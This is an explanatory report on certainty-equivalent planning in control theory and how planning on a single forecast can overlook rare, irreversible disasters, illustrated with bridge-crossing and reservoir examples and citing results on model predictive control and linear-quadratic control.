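# Certainty-equivalent planning and rare catastrophes

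## What certainty-equivalent planning is

Certainty-equivalent planning is a method for making a series of decisions when the future is uncertain. The planner, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, replaces each uncertain quantity with a single forecast and works out the best plan assuming every forecast is correct. It takes the first step of that plan, observes the result, and plans again. The method comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering systems over time, but it is also common in ordinary business. *The Parametric Cost Function Approximation* (Powell and Ghadimi, 2022) gives the examples of grid operators who plan generation on a single forecast of wind, sun and demand, airlines that schedule crews on fixed estimates of flight times, and retailers that stock their shelves in the same way.

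The name dates from the 1950s. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence*, a lecture from an online economics course, traces the idea to Herbert Simon in 1956 and to Henri Theil's *A note on certainty equivalence in dynamic planning* (1957). Simon and Theil proved that in problems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, a planner facing uncertainty can find the best action by treating its best available forecasts as certain. Outside such problems the method is usually an approximation, and often a good one. Its handling of very unlikely but ruinous outcomes is in doubt, because a plan built on one forecast may not account for them at all.

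### A drive, and a bridge

Car satellite navigation, one of Powell and Ghadimi's examples of a sequential decision problem, illustrates the vocabulary. The *state* is all the information needed to choose a road, which here means the car's location and the current estimate of the travel time on every road. The *action* is the road to take at the next junction. The *disturbance* is whatever happens after the choice and outside the driver's control, such as an accident that raises the estimates for half the town. The *cost* is the actual time the car spends on a road, which is known only after the car has driven it.

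A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state the car may be in. Theil called this a "strategy", a rule that determines each action from the information available at the time of that action. A route is less complete than a policy because it lists the turns but doesn't specify what to do if the ring road turns out to be closed.

The navigation system treats its current travel-time estimates as fixed, computes the shortest path to the destination, and announces the next turn. When the estimates change, it computes the path again. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) notes that the system plans the whole path even though events may force the driver off it.

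A delivery truck has to get across a river. Taking the bridge costs $10 in fuel and time, and a detour by a safe road costs $40. The bridge collapses once in a thousand crossings, causing a loss of $100,000. A planner that must use a single forecast will naturally assume the bridge holds, which is right 999 times in a thousand. Under that forecast the bridge is $30 cheaper, so the planner sends the truck across it. But the average cost of a crossing, counting collapses, is $10 plus a thousandth of $100,000, or $110, nearly three times the cost of the detour.

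### The planning loop

The full procedure has five steps.

1. Forecast: choose one value for each uncertain quantity, for the present and for every later period in the plan, using all the information to hand.
2. Solve: find the cheapest sequence of actions from the current state, on the assumption that the forecasts are correct.
3. Act: carry out the first action in the sequence and set the rest aside.
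4. Observe the state that actually results.
5. Return to the first step with updated forecasts.

Stanford's *EE365*, a course on control under uncertainty, divides certainty-equivalent planning between two components. A predictor produces forecasts, and a planner optimises as if they were right. A firm can therefore improve either component without changing the other. However, the planner receives only the forecasts, without their probabilities. It receives the same forecast, "bridge holds", whether the predicted chance of collapse is one in a thousand or one in a billion.

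If the task has a fixed end, each new problem is a little shorter than the last. If it has no fixed end, the planner looks a set number of steps ahead and moves that window forward each time it replans, using an end-of-horizon cost to represent everything beyond the window. Engineers call this model predictive control (MPC). The window creates a separate blind spot because, whatever the forecast, a disaster beyond it can affect the plan only through the end-of-horizon cost.

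### The two problems side by side

Write $x_t$ for the state at time $t$, $u_t$ for the action and $w_t$ for the disturbance. The next state follows from all three, $x_{t+1}=f_t(x_t,u_t,w_t)$. Each step costs $g_t(x_t,u_t)$, and the final state costs $g_T(x_T)$. The real problem is to choose a policy, a set of rules $\mu_t$ with $u_t=\mu_t(x_t)$, that makes the average total cost as low as possible:

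$$\min_{\mu_0,\dots,\mu_{T-1}}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} g_t(x_t,u_t)+g_T(x_T)\right]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for the average over everything the disturbances might do. The certainty-equivalent planner, standing in state $x_t$, puts a fixed value $\hat w_\tau$ in place of each disturbance from now on and solves

$$\min_{u_t,\dots,u_{T-1}}\ \sum_{\tau=t}^{T-1} g_\tau(x_\tau,u_\tau)+g_T(x_T)\quad\text{with}\quad x_{\tau+1}=f_\tau(x_\tau,u_\tau,\hat w_\tau)$$

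The planner no longer has to average over possible outcomes, and it solves for specific actions rather than rules for choosing them. This makes the problem far easier to solve, which is most of the method's appeal.

Another way to write the pair shows exactly where the disaster goes. Let $v_t(x)$ be the lowest cost still to come from state $x$. For the real problem and for the certainty-equivalent one, Stanford's course gives

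$$v^{*}_t(x)=\min_u\left(g_t(x,u)+\mathbb{E}\,v^{*}_{t+1}(f_t(x,u,w_t))\right)$$

$$v^{ce}_t(x)=\min_u\left(g_t(x,u)+v^{ce}_{t+1}(f_t(x,u,\hat w_t))\right)$$

For the truck, the averaged term is 0.999 × $0 + 0.001 × $100,000 = $100. The corresponding term in the second line is the cost of carrying on after a safe crossing, which is $0.

Replacing uncertain quantities with their expected values also loosens hard limits. *Certainty Equivalence Control-Based Heuristics in Multi-Stage Convex Stochastic Optimization Problems* (Yan and Reiffers-Masson, 2023) requires the limits to hold only on average in its simplified problem. The resulting plan can therefore break a limit in the real problem, so the paper gives ways to convert it into a plan that stays within the real limits.

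Definitions of certainty-equivalent planning differ in which disturbances they fix. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the version that fixes every disturbance "somewhat flawed" and recommends leaving the next one random while fixing the later ones. This is enough for a truck at the foot of the bridge that can still take the detour, because the calculation then includes the 100 dollars again. If the bridge is three junctions ahead, the plan still counts it as safe, and the truck may have passed the turning for the detour by the time the calculation includes the risk.

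Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-optimality bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems*, keep all future disturbances random and replace only the present state, which the planner cannot see directly, with an estimate that it treats as exact. In machine learning, the estimate treated as exact is often the model itself. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes fitting a model to data and then using the fitted parameters as if they were the true ones, and *Policy Optimization with Differentiable MPC* (2026) does this in each round with the most plausible model so far. The bridge could fail because the planner ignored uncertainty about future disturbances, such as a flood next week, about the present state, such as an existing crack, or about the model, such as the strength of the steel.

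### What serves as the forecast

A *nominal value* is the single value that replaces an uncertain quantity, and the method does not specify how to choose it. Options in Stanford's course include the most likely value, the mean (rounded, if necessary, to a value that can occur), a typical value, a prediction from a statistical model or from experts, and even one random draw. Powell and Ghadimi suggest a percentile. They object that ordinary route planning does not account for roads with long tails, meaning a small chance of a very long delay. A planner that uses, say, the 90th percentile of each road's travel time will tend to avoid those roads while still solving the same kind of shortest-path problem.

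The mean has a special standing because of Simon's and Theil's theorem. *Semilinear Dynamic Programming* (2025) obtains the deterministic problem "by setting all random variables to their expected values". Van de Water and Willems (1981), in *The Certainty Equivalence Property in Stochastic Control Theory*, showed that this instruction is ambiguous, because the result depends on which variables describe the system. Suppose one modeller uses a quantity $a$ that is equally likely to be 0 or 4, so its mean is 2. Another modeller describes the same system by the square root $b$, which is 0 or 2 and has a mean of 1. Setting $b$ to its mean corresponds to $a = 1$, so the two modellers get different "equivalent" problems for the same system.

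The bridge example has the same ambiguity, with more at stake. If a planner averages *whether the bridge holds*, it gets 0.999, rounds that to "holds", and sends the truck across. If it instead averages *the cost of a crossing*, it gets 110 dollars and takes the detour. It plans on a single number in both cases, so the choice of which quantity to forecast can be as much to blame for overlooking the disaster as the use of a single number.

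Including the rare event in the mean does not guarantee a sensible plan either. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* (2024) give an example with two possible actions, −1 and +1, and a loss equal to the distance between the action and an uncertain number. The number is −1 in all but one case in a thousand, and 999 in the remaining case, so its mean is 0, a value it never takes. If the planner assumes the number is 0, the two actions tie. A planner that happens to pick +1 has an average loss of 2.996, compared with 1 for −1. The rare value has pulled the forecast away from −1, and the planner has chosen the worse action for all but one case in a thousand.

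Van de Water and Willems avoid the ambiguity by finding the best action in each possible world, as if the planner knew which world it was in, and then averaging those actions. This gives the same answer however one writes the system down. It adds little caution about the bridge, because the detour is the right action in one world out of a thousand whether a collapse costs a thousand dollars or a billion.

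### Two bad assumptions that partly cancel

In the lecture *ConvexOptimizationII-Lecture17*, Stephen Boyd, who teaches optimisation at Stanford, calls it "quite stupid" to do what one would do if the forecast were perfect, but says this works shockingly well in many cases. His explanation is that the method makes two bad assumptions at once. It assumes that the forecast is perfect and that the planner will have no *recourse*, meaning no chance to change later actions after learning more. The second assumption does no further harm once the first is made, because someone with a perfect forecast has no use for recourse. In reality the forecast is wrong, and the planner has recourse because it solves the problem again at every step.

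Certainty-equivalent planning computes each plan as if every future disturbance were known, then keeps correcting it. Boyd describes two extremes for comparison. A prescient planner, which knows every disturbance in advance, performs at least as well as any real planner can. A planner that fixes all its actions at the start performs worse than one that can adjust its actions along the way. The best real policy performs somewhere between the two extremes.

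Certainty-equivalent planning can work well, as a queueing example from Stanford's course shows. Customers arrive at random in five queues, each with room for three, and two servers choose whom to serve over ten periods. The problem is small enough to solve exactly. The certainty-equivalent planner assumed that in every period one customer would arrive in the first queue, one in the fifth and none elsewhere. This forecast was crude, since the true chances of an arrival ranged from 0.17 to 0.60. Yet over 10,000 simulated runs the planner's average cost was 57.04, less than 3 per cent above the optimal policy's 55.55, even though the two policies prescribed different actions in nearly 38 per cent of situations. According to the slides, the problem has many nearly optimal policies, and a planner that takes proper account of the dynamics and the costs will tend to choose one of them.

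The possible losses in those queues are small, however, because no queue can grow beyond three customers. At worst, a period ends with all five queues full and a few customers turned away, with a penalty of at most 9.27 for each. A mistaken forecast does little harm, and the next plan makes up for it. The cancellation that Boyd describes depends on this chance to correct mistakes. When a collapse leaves nothing to correct, the planner really has no recourse but the forecast is still imperfect, so the two assumptions no longer offset each other.

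A certainty-equivalent policy also never pays to learn the true state before acting, even when it could, because it already treats its estimate as the truth. Bozkurt and colleagues point this out for their own version. Suppose the danger in the bridge is a crack already present, and an engineer can detect it without fail for 5 dollars. A certainty-equivalent planner would not choose to inspect, even though inspecting first and taking the detour only if there is a crack costs about 15 dollars on average, compared with 40 for the detour and 110 for crossing blind.

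### The other meaning of "certainty equivalent"

In decision theory, the similar term "certainty equivalent" means something else. It is the sure amount that a person values exactly as much as a gamble. If someone is indifferent between 40 dollars in hand and a coin toss for 100 dollars or nothing, then 40 dollars is their certainty equivalent for that toss. The certainty equivalent $c$ satisfies $u(c)=\mathbb{E}[u(W)]$, where $W$ is the uncertain payment and $u$ is the person's utility function, which measures how much each sum is worth to them. Researchers ask people for these amounts to work out their utility functions, and *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement* describes this as one of the two most common procedures.

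The two meanings can give very different numbers for the same risk. To an owner who cares only about average cost, crossing the bridge is as bad as a certain bill of $110. An owner who dreads large losses might accept a certain bill of $200 to avoid the risk. Both figures are certainty equivalents in the decision-theory sense, and both account for the probability and severity of a collapse. A certainty-equivalent planner in the control-theory sense forecasts that the bridge will hold and plans for a cost of $10. The rest of this report uses the control-theory meaning.

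### Three kinds of overlooked outcome

A planner can fail to take account of a disaster in three different ways, and it helps to have a separate word for each.

A *dropped* outcome is in the planner's model but absent from its forecast. The truck's planner has a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapse in its tables but plans as if there will be no collapse. A method that used more of the model would take that chance into account. The very long travel times on Powell and Ghadimi's long-tailed roads are also dropped outcomes if the system stores the whole distribution of travel times but gives the route finder only the mean.

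A *misjudged* outcome is in the model but has the wrong probability or severity. Say the last survey of a bridge is ten years old, the bridge has rusted since, and the true chance of collapse is one in a hundred. Averaging over every outcome in the model does not help much, because the average is calculated from the wrong probability or severity.

A *missing* outcome is not in the model at all. For example, if the planner's list of possible outcomes for a bridge contains only "clear" and "congested", the planner will not consider a collapse, however thorough its computation.

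Of these three faults, certainty-equivalent planning itself causes only the dropped outcomes. An expected-cost planner, which chooses the policy with the lowest average cost over all modelled outcomes, would misjudge the rusting bridge just as badly and would also miss a collapse that its model lacks. A planner in use may have all three faults at once, and it is hard to tell from the wreck alone which one caused it.

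### Cautious compared with what?

A planner can only be called insufficiently cautious in comparison with something else, and people who argue about the method do not always make the same comparison. There are at least three possible comparisons.

One test compares the planner's choice with the expected-cost policy under its own model. This is the mildest test, since the planner only has to make proper use of what it already has. The truck's planner fails when the loss is 100,000 dollars. It passes when the loss is 20,000 dollars, because a crossing then costs 30 dollars on average and the detour costs 40. But it passes by luck, since it never included the loss in its calculation.

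The planner can also be compared with the expected-cost policy under the true probabilities. If the loss is still 20,000 dollars but the true chance of collapse is one in 200, a crossing costs 110 dollars on average, and the truck should go around. But an expected-cost planner using the old figure of one in a thousand would also have crossed, so a failure on this test may come from the estimate rather than from planning on a single forecast.

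The third is a risk-averse standard, which gives a rare large loss more weight than its share of the average. An owner may reasonably pay 40 dollars every time to remove a risk that costs 30 on average, if one collapse would close the business. Boyd tells his students that anyone who agreed to minimise the average cost has no ground for complaint when a few runs turn out very expensive, and should have put the dislike of large losses into the cost function at the start. That seems right as a rule for engineers, though it assumes that the people who set the objective also bear the losses. A related kind of caution concerns the model more than the losses. In QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty*, a decision maker who distrusts the model deliberately distorts the probabilities used in forecasts.

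### The argument to be tested

The strongest case against certainty-equivalent planning rests on three premises, each of which has exceptions. For instance, a planner that forecasts the mean cost of every road does include the risk of a collapse in its single forecast.

1. A certainty-equivalent planner judges every action by what it costs in one future, the future its forecasts describe.
2. Rare disasters are not in that future.
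3. Replanning responds to a disaster only after the planner has seen it or some sign of it, which is too late when the harm is irreversible and no sign came in time.
4. Therefore the planner takes risks that it should refuse, where "should" refers to one of the three standards: the planner's own model, the true probabilities, or an aversion to large losses.

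## When a single forecast is enough

In the class of problems that Simon and Theil studied, a planner who knows that an enormous shock is possible can plan on the mean alone and still choose the action with the lowest average cost. The case against certainty-equivalent planning therefore fails for these problems.

The theorem grew out of research on planning factory production, which the US Air Force and the Office of Naval Research funded in the 1950s at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, where Simon was a professor. Klein's *The Cold War Hot House for Modeling Strategies* recounts that the researchers needed a rule for setting monthly production, workforce and inventory that a middle manager could work out in a few hours on a desk calculator and an untrained operative could update in five minutes a month. Simon worked backwards from a mathematical technique, the Laplace transform, to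 the cost function that suited it. That function was quadratic, so the choice of a quadratic cost was at least partly a matter of convenience.

The theorem requires the next state to be a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus a disturbance. The cost must be quadratic, meaning that it grows with the square of the distance from a target, and there must be no hard limits on states or actions. Under these conditions, a planner that replaces every disturbance with its mean, given the information available at the time, follows the optimal policy. This holds for any disturbance distribution with a finite variance, Gaussian or not, including one with a rare and very large shock.

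### One step of the proof

The keeper of a reservoir wants to hold the water at a target level. Let $x$ be today's level in millimetres above the target, $u$ the change the keeper makes (negative for a release) and $w$ the overnight inflow. The keeper pays the square of the change plus the square of tomorrow's deviation from the target:

$$C=u^2+(x+u+w)^2$$

Let $m$ be the mean inflow and $\sigma^2$ its variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Split the inflow into its mean and a surprise, $w=m+(w-m)$. The surprise averages zero, so the term that multiplies it by the action disappears from the average cost:

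$$\mathbb{E}[C]=u^2+(x+u+m)^2+\sigma^2$$

The first two terms are the keeper's loss if the inflow were certain to equal $m$. The third does not contain $u$, so a more variable inflow raises the expected loss but leaves the best action at $u=-(x+m)/2$.

Chuang, Danielson and Borrelli (2014), in *Optimality of certainty equivalence in expected value problems for uncertain linear systems*, give the same calculation for systems with many state variables and many periods. Once the planner has chosen the best last action, the remaining cost is again a quadratic function of the state plus a constant, so the same calculation applies to the period before, and so on back to the first.

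QuantEcon's lecture checks the result numerically on a small system, raising the standard deviation of the noise from 0 to 3. At every noise level, the best rule is to push back with about 0.52 times the current deviation. By the lecture's formula, the total discounted loss rises by about 28 for each unit of noise variance.

### A flood once in a thousand nights

Two reservoirs both start the night at the target level. The first receives 1 millimetre every night. The second receives 1,000 millimetres on one night in a thousand and nothing on the others. The mean inflow is 1 millimetre in both, so both keepers should release half a millimetre. The average nightly penalty is then 0.5 for the first reservoir and 999.5 for the second. The second penalty is very large, but no other release would make it smaller, and releasing nothing would raise it to 1,000.

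Ignoring everything about the flood except its mean is correct here because the cost is quadratic and the release doesn't make the flood smaller or less likely. Releasing one more millimetre lowers the cost by roughly twice tomorrow's level. On the flood night that is about 2,000, but the flood comes once in a thousand nights, so the average saving is about 2, the same as with a steady inflow of 1 millimetre.

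Now suppose the top of the dam's wall is 990 millimetres above the target, and water going over it destroys a town at a cost of 10 million. Releasing half a millimetre now has an average cost of about 11,000, because the flood reaches 999.5 millimetres and goes over the wall. Releasing 10 millimetres keeps the flood level with the top of the wall and lowers the average cost to 1,180. The certainty-equivalent keeper still releases half a millimetre, whatever the town is worth, because the forecast puts tomorrow's water only half a millimetre above the target, far below the top of the wall.

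A quadratic cost cannot represent that wall, because its slope rises steadily and the millimetre that floods the town adds hardly more to the cost than the one before it. Giving deviations a heavier weight does not help, since it raises the penalty for small and large ones in the same proportion. And with linear dynamics and no limits on releases, the keeper can bring the water down the next day however high it has risen. But a real disaster often leads to a *dead end*, a state from which no action can restore an acceptable outcome.

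### What fails without each condition

**The forecast must be the mean.** Stanford's slides set the forecast to zero for noise that averages zero, and state that the certainty-equivalent policy is not optimal when the mean differs from zero. That is true only if the planner leaves its forecast at zero; read literally, it contradicts the theorem. If inflow averages 10 millimetres, a keeper who starts at the target and forecasts zero has an expected loss of 100 plus the variance. Forecasting 10 reduces it to 50 plus the variance, which is the minimum. Chuang and colleagues explicitly allow disturbances with a nonzero mean.

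**The noise must be additive.** Suppose a valve is unreliable, so that an intended release of $r$ removes $r(1+e)$, where the error $e$ averages zero and has variance $s^2$. If the keeper cares only about ending at the target, the quantity to minimize is the average squared distance from it, $(x-r)^2+s^2r^2$. The noise term depends on the action, and the best release is $x/(1+s^2)$. With $s^2=1$, that is half of what a certainty-equivalent keeper would release. The earlier bridge example also breaks this condition, because the truck's choice of road determines whether a collapse can hurt it.

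**The dynamics must be linear.** Otherwise, using the mean disturbance does not give the mean result. In the earlier example of a quantity and its square root, planning on the mean root gave a value of 1 for the quantity, although its mean was 2.

**There must be no hard limits.** The University of Iowa's *Quadratic Criterion / Linear Dynamics* warns that the linear rule that solves the Carnegie production problem can prescribe negative values, but a factory cannot employ a negative number of workers. Adding limits to the problem rules out such plans, but the proof of certainty equivalence then fails. The future cost becomes piecewise quadratic, with a different quadratic for each combination of limits that binds. A shock can push the state from one piece into another, so its variance no longer adds the same constant to the expected cost of every action.

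Chuang and colleagues show that the theorem still holds under limits when only one step remains, and over longer periods in regions of the state space where certain limits never bind. For one building heated and cooled through its slabs, they found that these regions covered the whole operating range. But their planner uses the mean only to calculate costs. Its plans must still stay within the limits under every disturbance the model allows, which is much more cautious than basing the whole plan on one forecast.

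### Estimating and acting as separate jobs

Often the planner cannot see the state directly. Say the keeper has only a noisy gauge, and let $\hat x$ be the mean level given all the readings so far. The average squared level is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x^2\mid\text{readings}]=\hat x^2+\mathrm{Var}(x\mid\text{readings})$$

A release shifts the true level and the estimate by the same amount, so it doesn't change the estimation error. The variance of the error is therefore another constant, and the keeper can plan as if the estimate were exact.

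Control theorists call this the *separation principle*. One engineer can design the estimator and another the controller, and the two parts together are still optimal. With Gaussian noise, the estimator is the Kalman filter, which corrects the estimate after each reading by an amount that depends on how reliable the reading is. With other kinds of noise, finding the mean may require a more complicated filter.

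In QuantEcon's economic version of the theorem, the best forecasting rule depends only on how the environment behaves, and the best rule for acting on forecasts depends only on the planner's goals and technology. If floods become more common, the keeper needs a new forecasting rule but can keep the old rule for acting on forecasts. Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent later extended the theorem to planners who distrust their own model.

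The separation principle also explains when a planner loses nothing by never paying for information. The keeper's releases cannot improve the gauge readings, so the keeper cannot learn more by changing them. In contrast, the 5-dollar inspection of the cracked bridge changes what the planner knows before it chooses a road.

### Close to the theorem

Few real problems meet all the conditions, so it matters how quickly the losses grow when a problem departs from them. *Fourth-order suboptimality of nominal model predictive control in the presence of uncertainty* (Messerer, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2024) analyses nonlinear systems with smooth costs, no hard limits and bounded noise scaled by a factor $\sigma$. It proves that, for small $\sigma$, the extra cost of certainty-equivalent planning grows only as $\sigma^4$, so halving the noise cuts the extra cost about sixteenfold.

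Noise that averages zero changes the best action only by an amount of order $\sigma^2$, so a planner that ignores the noise makes an error of that size. Near the bottom of a smooth cost curve, the extra cost is proportional to the square of the error, so it is of order $\sigma^4$.

In a numerical example from Messerer and colleagues, the controller steers a state towards zero over ten steps and incurs a steep penalty if the state falls below −0.1. Each step adds a shock of $+\sigma$ or $-\sigma$ with equal probability. For some starting points, the fourth-power pattern no longer holds once $\sigma$ reaches roughly 0.1, when the shocks are large enough to trigger the penalty. Messerer and colleagues conclude that planners which account for uncertainty can do much better only when disturbances are large or there are constraints.

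Rare catastrophes tend to involve both. The result also applies to noise that shrinks in size, so it does not cover a flood that becomes rarer but no smaller.

A weaker guarantee covers some non-smooth costs. If the cost is the distance between the action and an uncertain quantity, the average cost of planning on the mean is at most three times the optimum. The lecture notes *Certainty equivalence* credit this bound to Hans Witsenhausen's 1969 work. The earlier example with actions −1 and +1 nearly reaches it, with an average cost of 2.996 against an optimum of 1. The bound holds however rare or large the shock, because each extra unit of distance adds the same cost. No such bound applies to the bridge example. Crossing costs 2.75 times as much as the detour on average when a collapse costs 100,000 dollars, and about 25 times as much when it costs a million.

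Stanford's examples suggest that the method can work well even where the theorem does not apply. The queue planner described earlier came within 3 per cent of the optimum. The exact forecast hardly mattered, since assuming that one customer would arrive in the fifth queue each period, and none in the first, gave a different policy that was also nearly optimal.

Another example keeps the linear dynamics and quadratic cost but restricts each control to between −1 and 1. The system has eight state variables and two controls, and runs for 50 periods. One controller calculates the best unrestricted action and clips it to the permitted range, at an average cost of 1641.8. The certainty-equivalent planner includes the limits in its plan, and its average cost is 1135.3, about 31 per cent lower. The optimal cost is unknown. The unrestricted problem gives a lower bound of 85, which is too loose to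 be much use, but according to the slides, more sophisticated bounds put the planner very near the optimum. Neither controller accounts for the spread of the noise, so the comparison shows the value of planning around the limits.

The supply-chain example has long-tailed noise, which makes it more relevant to rare events. A firm moves goods through four warehouses, facing random wholesale prices and demands. It knows the current prices and demands, assumes all later ones will equal their means, and plans 30 periods ahead. It makes an average profit of 1.69 per period, which the slides suggest is close to the best possible. But extreme prices and demands can't hurt the firm much here, because it can stop buying when wholesale prices jump and loses only the extra sales when demand does.

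### When the planner has to learn the model

The guarantees so far assume that the planner knows how the system works, which engineers usually have to estimate from data. Mania, Tu and Recht (2019), in *Certainty Equivalence is Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control*, proved that if the estimated parameters are off by at most a small $\varepsilon$, treating them as exact adds at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$ to the cost. The result holds for linear systems with quadratic costs and Gaussian noise, whether or not the controller sees the state directly. Since the estimation error typically shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ with $N$ samples, the extra cost shrinks as $1/N$.

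The guarantee applies only when $\varepsilon$ is small enough, and a simple case shows why. Let $x_{t+1}=ax_t+u_t+w_t$, where the noise $w_t$ averages zero, and let the cost be the average of $x^2$. The certainty-equivalent controller sets $u_t=-\hat a x_t$, where $\hat a$ is its estimate of $a$, which leaves $x_{t+1}=(a-\hat a)x_t+w_t$. If $e$ is the error $a-\hat a$, the long-run cost exceeds the optimum by a fraction $e^2/(1-e^2)$. An error of 0.1 adds 1 per cent, an error of 0.5 adds 33 per cent, and an error of 0.9 adds 426 per cent. At an error of 1 or more, the system is unstable and the cost is infinite.

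Mania and colleagues compared their result with one for a robust controller, which allows for a range of possible models. The best bound then available on the robust controller's performance loss shrank only in proportion to $\varepsilon$, but it held for much larger errors. They concluded that robustness matters when uncertainty is moderate. John Doyle had shown in 1978 that even an optimal controller for a partially observed linear system may tolerate almost no error in its model.

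*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) improves the guarantee for robust control from $1/\sqrt N$ to $1/N$, the same rate as for certainty equivalence but with a worse constant. The paper also studies domain randomization, which chooses one controller to perform well on average across many plausible models and matches certainty equivalence when there is enough data. Robust control still has an advantage when data are scarce, because it can stabilise the system with a less accurate estimate.

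For nonlinear systems, the guarantees need more assumptions. Liu, Shi and De Schutter (2024), in *Certainty-Equivalence Model Predictive Control*, bound the ratio between the planner's cost and that of an ideal controller that knows the true model and plans over an infinite horizon. The bound depends on the model error and the planning horizon. A longer horizon is better if the model is perfect; otherwise, engineers can minimise the bound to choose a reasonable starting horizon. The analysis assumes that there are no random disturbances and that the model error does not move the system's resting point, so it does not cover floods of any size.

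*Certainty-equivalent adaptive MPC for uncertain nonlinear systems* (Kohler, 2026) allows disturbances and has the planner update its model as it goes. The total tracking error and the total violation of state constraints grow at most in proportion to the energy of the noise and disturbances plus the drift in the true parameters. Energy is a sum of squares, so one shock of 1,000 counts as much as a million shocks of 1. The uncertainty can be arbitrarily large if the system is stable without control. Otherwise, it must be small and the state must start within a certain region.

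In one of Kohler's simulations, an unstable quadrotor flies around obstacles. A bound on total violation is useful if each crossing of a limit does a little more harm, but less useful if the limit is a wall the quadrotor could hit.

*Inherent Stochastic Robustness of Model Predictive Control to Large and Infrequent Disturbances* (McAllister and Rawlings, 2021) comes closest to the subject of rare disasters. It considers large disturbances such as equipment breakdowns, long delays and price spikes, and proves that MPC with a single forecast of no disturbance can still keep the system near its target in a probabilistic sense if these disturbances are rare enough.

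McAllister and Rawlings also assume in their proof that no disturbance ever leaves the planner with an unsolvable problem, and they limit how far one disturbance can set the system back. They argue that this is often reasonable for production scheduling, where a factory can return to its normal schedule from any state if the horizon is long enough. The guarantee therefore covers rare shocks from which the system can recover, such as a broken machine, but not a bridge that collapses with the truck on it.

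### What a good average can hide

The low average costs in Stanford's examples come from simulations, which can easily miss a rare loss. Suppose the bridge collapses once in a million crossings and the loss is 100 million dollars. The average cost of crossing is still 110 dollars, but an engineer who simulates 10,000 crossings has a 99 per cent chance of seeing no collapse and reporting an average of 10 dollars. In the original example, with odds of one in a thousand, the engineer would see about ten collapses, and the reported average would still typically be off by about 30 dollars.

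If 10,000 simulated runs produce no disaster, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the simulated probability of disaster is below about 3 in 10,000. If a disaster loses 100,000 dollars, the average loss could still be as high as 30 dollars per crossing, which equals the bridge's entire advantage over the detour.

If the model includes the collapse, the engineer can avoid this sampling problem by multiplying the collapse's probability by the loss it would cause. More simulations would also help, but only with outcomes that the model describes correctly. A simulator that draws its shocks from the planner's own model will produce misjudged outcomes at the wrong rate or severity, and will never produce outcomes that the model omits. The "optimal" policy used for comparison has the same fault, so a planner can come within 3 per cent of it and still take far too much risk.

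## How a rare disaster drops out of the plan

A certainty-equivalent planner can miss a rare collapse every time, even with the right probability in its tables, whereas a simulation can miss one by chance. The bridge example shows where in the planner's calculation this happens.

### A flood at the bridge

Suppose floods cause the bridge to collapse. The river stands at its normal level, 0 metres, on 999 days in a thousand and rises 10 metres on the remaining day. Any level above 5 metres destroys the bridge, which adds 100,000 dollars to the 10-dollar cost of crossing. The detour still costs 40 dollars.

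The forecast is 0 metres if the planner uses the most likely level, and 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 metres if it uses the mean. The bridge stands at either level, so in both cases the planner puts the cost of crossing at 10 dollars and sends the truck over, although the true average cost is 110 dollars.

The possibility of a flood raises the mean water level from zero to one centimetre, but the bridge fails only at five metres, so the forecast includes no collapse. The mean would pass five metres only if a flood were more likely than not. The detour has the lower average cost once the chance of a flood exceeds 3 in 10,000, because the bridge saves 30 dollars and a collapse loses 100,000. Between those two probabilities, the mean-level planner takes the wrong road however large the loss, because its calculation leaves the loss out. With a 49 per cent chance of a flood, it forecasts 4.9 metres of water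 and crosses, at an average cost of 49,010 dollars.

As before, a planner that averages the cost of crossing rather than the water level gets 110 dollars and takes the detour. Planners average the wrong quantity for a practical reason. A river authority can forecast the water level without knowing anything about trucks, and everyone along the river can use the forecast. An average loss, however, applies only to a particular action by a particular user. Calculating it for one crossing takes a line of arithmetic, but for a twenty-step plan the planner would need the average loss of every action in every state it might reach. This is the full expected-cost problem that certainty-equivalent planning was meant to avoid.

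Ignoring the possibility of collapse matters more as the number of crossings grows. Suppose a firm sends 1,000 trucks over 1,000 such bridges, on rivers that flood independently of one another. Each forecast of "no flood" is 99.9 per cent reliable, but the chance that at least one bridge collapses is $1-0.999^{1000}$, or about 63 per cent. A planner that forecasts each crossing separately still expects no collapse on any of them. If it instead forecast the most likely total for the year, it would expect one collapse, which has a probability of 36.81 per cent, against 36.77 per cent for none. It would then compare 110,000 dollars for the bridges with 40,000 for the detours, and choose the detours.

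### Jensen's inequality

In *The Flaw of Averages*, Savage (2002) tells of a statistician who drowns while fording a river that is three feet deep on average. Savage also describes a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic each month because average demand is 5,000. If demand is exactly 5,000, no stock spoils and no customer goes without. Stock spoils when demand is lower, and customers go without when it is higher, so the company has planned for the month with the lowest possible cost.

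The mathematics behind such cases is Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. A function is convex if its curve bends upwards, so that each further step to the right adds at least as much as the step before. For any convex function $f$ and uncertain quantity $X$,

$$f(\mathbb{E}[X])\le\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$$

If $f$ is a cost, the cost at the average is never more than the average cost. To see why, draw a straight line that touches the curve at the mean $m$. A convex curve never dips below that line, so if the line has slope $k$,

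$$f(x)\ge f(m)+k(x-m)$$

Now average both sides. Since $x-m$ averages zero, the last term disappears and the inequality remains.

The cost of crossing the bridge is not a convex function of the water level, because it stays at 10 dollars up to 5 metres, then jumps to 100,010 dollars and stays there. But the proof only needs a straight line that touches the cost curve at the mean level and never rises above it. When the mean is below 5 metres, the flat line at 10 dollars meets this condition, so the planner can only underestimate the cost of crossing. If the river flooded on six days in ten, the mean level would be 6 metres and no such line would exist. The planner would then treat collapse as certain and put the cost at 100,010 dollars, when the true average would be 60,010 dollars.

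A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare uses Jensen's inequality to warn against planning on the average or the most likely value. Strictly, the inequality applies only to the average. Planning on the most likely value can mislead even when the cost is linear, because it ignores every less likely outcome.

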